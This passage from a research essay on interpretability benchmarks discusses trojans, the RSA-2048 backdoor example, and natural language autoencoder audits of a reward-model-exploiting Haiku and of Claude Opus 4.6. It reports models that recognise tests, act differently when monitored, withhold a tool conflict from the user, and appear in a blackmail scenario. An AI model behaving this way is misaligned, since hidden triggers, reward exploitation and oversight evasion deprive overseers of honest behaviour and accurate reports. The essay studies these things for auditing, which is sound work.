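Researchers disagree about how to use benchmark scores. Casper in effect treats trojan discovery as a basic sanity check. He and his colleagues think a useful tool should be able to help with it, but they warn that it is not a "perfect or sufficient measure" of a tool's value. Casper also hopes benchmarks will help the field advance. He told Filan that image classification advanced because researchers kept trying to beat shared benchmarks and found useful combinations of methods along the way, which has rarely happened in interpretability.

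Zhong and colleagues, who built the Pando benchmark, used a programming agent to raise their investigator's score on it. The gain came partly from better use of the labelled examples, but someone who saw only the final score might have credited all of it to better reading of the model's internals.

The researcher Zach Furman warns that people can't simply maximise the score on an interpretability benchmark as they might on a general-knowledge test such as MMLU. If the benchmark's makers train a model realistically, they can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, as Gupta and colleagues did for InterpBench, the algorithm and the training may be unrealistic. Furman doesn't think this dilemma is unsolvable, and he still considers work with known answers very valuable. But he argues that a benchmark can't replace the ordinary scientific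 work of looking for other explanations of a good result.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind, favours judging tools on practical tasks. It recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, then choose a measurable task that stands in for it (a proxy task), and try simple methods first. One suggested task is to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Another is to find the hidden goal of a model organism, so this approach still uses implanted models.

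Nanda's talk about this change of direction, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), uses the example of Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being tested. In that work, simple steering worked better than more complex methods. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's proposal, reports that subtracting a vector associated with awareness of being tested raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's misalignment score from 0% to 8%.

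The review supports the general approach but objects that it gives researchers no way to notice when a proxy task stops reflecting the real goal. In the Sonnet example, for instance, the 8% may be closer to how the model would behave in ordinary use, but steering can also cause odd behaviour. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty sometimes gave answers that suggested misalignment when there was none. Practical tasks therefore need controls as much as artificial ones do, and they may lack a known answer that would expose mistakes.

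### Deception without an answer key

Casper argues that trojans closely resemble one of the most worrying natural faults. In his interview with Filan, he describes a system that behaves well until it meets a signal that won't occur during testing. In an example he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the signal is the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. Testers could hardly find this trigger by trying inputs, because they would have to factor the number. If they could inspect the network's internals, they might find the part that checks for the factors.

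Casper calls such a fault deceptive whether or not the model is hiding it, and he thinks finding one differs from finding a trojan mostly in practical ways. With this broad definition, benchmark makers don't have to ask what a model intends. The definition covers a model that waits for a rare trigger, but not one that subtly misleads its users in every conversation.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's narrower definition also requires an aim to deceive. Nobody can yet confidently label examples by that standard in either implanted or ordinary models, so researchers can't check whether results on one carry over to the other. A detector that scored 95% on models trained to say false things might have learned to recognise deception, or only the effects of that training. Testing it on natural deception would show which, but that requires natural examples whose labels we trust. A benchmark can still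 show that a tool detects false statements or a specific harmful behaviour.

### Natural language autoencoders on an implant

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic tested one tool on both an implanted objective and natural faults. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study, although the second keeps only the earlier layers. The first receives an activation list h and writes a description z of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the list. Training reduces

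loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt list. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt list will usually be less accurate. The researchers measure success as

share of variation explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation list. If guessing h̄ every time gave an average error of 0.50 and the trained pair gave 0.15, the score would be 0.70. The autoencoders they evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

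This loss does not require descriptions to be readable or true. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and later penalised large changes in writing style. The descriptions still contained many false details. Broad claims about a text's subject were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check this only for claims about the text, not for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

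The implanted test used the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits errors in reward models. An investigator agent had to discover that the model was aware its odd behaviours exploited known errors. The researchers based the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it didn't know about the published audit. They trained the autoencoder on general text, without the synthetic documents that had taught Haiku about these errors.

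With the autoencoder, the agent could succeed without searching any training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the autoencoder's descriptions included this as a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder also helped when the agent could search all of the training data. It didn't help when the agent could search only the original training data, because a search for "reward model" quickly led to the documents. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help in any of these conditions.

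This is a good result, but it has three weaknesses as evidence about ordinary models.

The researchers chose a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

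The part that writes descriptions also started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had absorbed the documents too. Its descriptions may sometimes have come from that training instead of from the activation. Giving it activations from an unaltered Haiku would help to tell the two sources apart. The difference matters for a benchmark of tools that read activations, though an auditor might not care where a correct clue came from.

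The researchers changed the marking rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. They adjusted the rules until the marking model's marks matched those of two authors on 22 reports, then kept the rules fixed for every run. The change seems reasonable, but it probably helped the autoencoder more than it helped a search of the training data.

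### Corroborating what the tool found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Nobody had implanted faults in that model, so the researchers had to check the tool's suggestions by other means.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five conversations where the model switched to a different language each time, the descriptions referred to that language well before the reply and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

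The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not, and they later found such examples in the training data. This is strong corroboration because the tool had suggested a specific cause and the training data existed independently of the tool. But these are selected case studies, and they don't show how many other suggestions went unconfirmed.

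In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method, tracing the influence of sparse-autoencoder features, also showed that an early calculation ending in 91 outweighed the calculator's result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The second method supports the claim that the model worked out the answer early, but it doesn't show what the model intended.

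The hardest claim to check was that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. As with deception, nobody has an answer key for this belief. The researchers therefore changed conditions that should make it more or less likely:

- They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The tool flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of the evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.
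- They steered the model towards or away from representing a test. On all six evaluations where they tried both directions, the tool's measure moved as expected.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

These results are fairly good evidence that the measure responds to something related to the belief. The steering result is the weakest of the three because the steering vector came from prompts that mentioned testing, so it might make the descriptions mention tests whatever the model believed. The measure also doesn't show how often the model holds the belief. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from replies thousands of tokens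 long.

The altered Haiku shows how often an investigator finds one known objective, while the Opus 4.6 audit shows that the tool can lead people to real faults but not how many it misses. Developers could combine the two approaches by turning solved cases of natural faults into benchmark items. For example, Anthropic could give the early Opus 4.6 to investigators who don't know about the translation error and see which tools help them find it. Such a benchmark would be biased towards faults that people have already found, but the faults would be natural rather than implanted.

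### Larger models that suspect a test

Most published model organisms are much smaller than the models that auditors worry about most. Pando's have 2 billion parameters, and AuditBench's main models have 70 billion. Outsiders would need the weights of leading companies' models to build larger ones, and those companies rarely release them. Larger size alone may not make a tool fail. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 did better than those for two smaller Claude models on four of five tests, but the comparison is uncertain because the models differ in other ways.

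Longer tasks may be a bigger obstacle. The natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, and its makers consider running it on every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An investigator can examine all of a short benchmark conversation, but has to choose where to look in a long programming session and may miss the relevant moment, as happened in the blackmail scenario.

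Leading models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests such models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. AISI also found that models sometimes perform differently when they are being monitored, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

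*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a related tendency. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a specific choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% figure also depends on the accuracy of the interpretability tools, which a benchmark is supposed to establish.

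If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, questioning it may reveal less than questioning a model organism that suspects nothing. A white-box tool that added little in AuditBench might then be more useful on a leading model. But the tool could also do worse, because the model's thoughts about being tested might obscure the evidence the tool is meant to find. Benchmark makers could check which happens by measuring how often their model organisms suspect a test, then comparing the same tools on prompts that raise or lower that suspicion.
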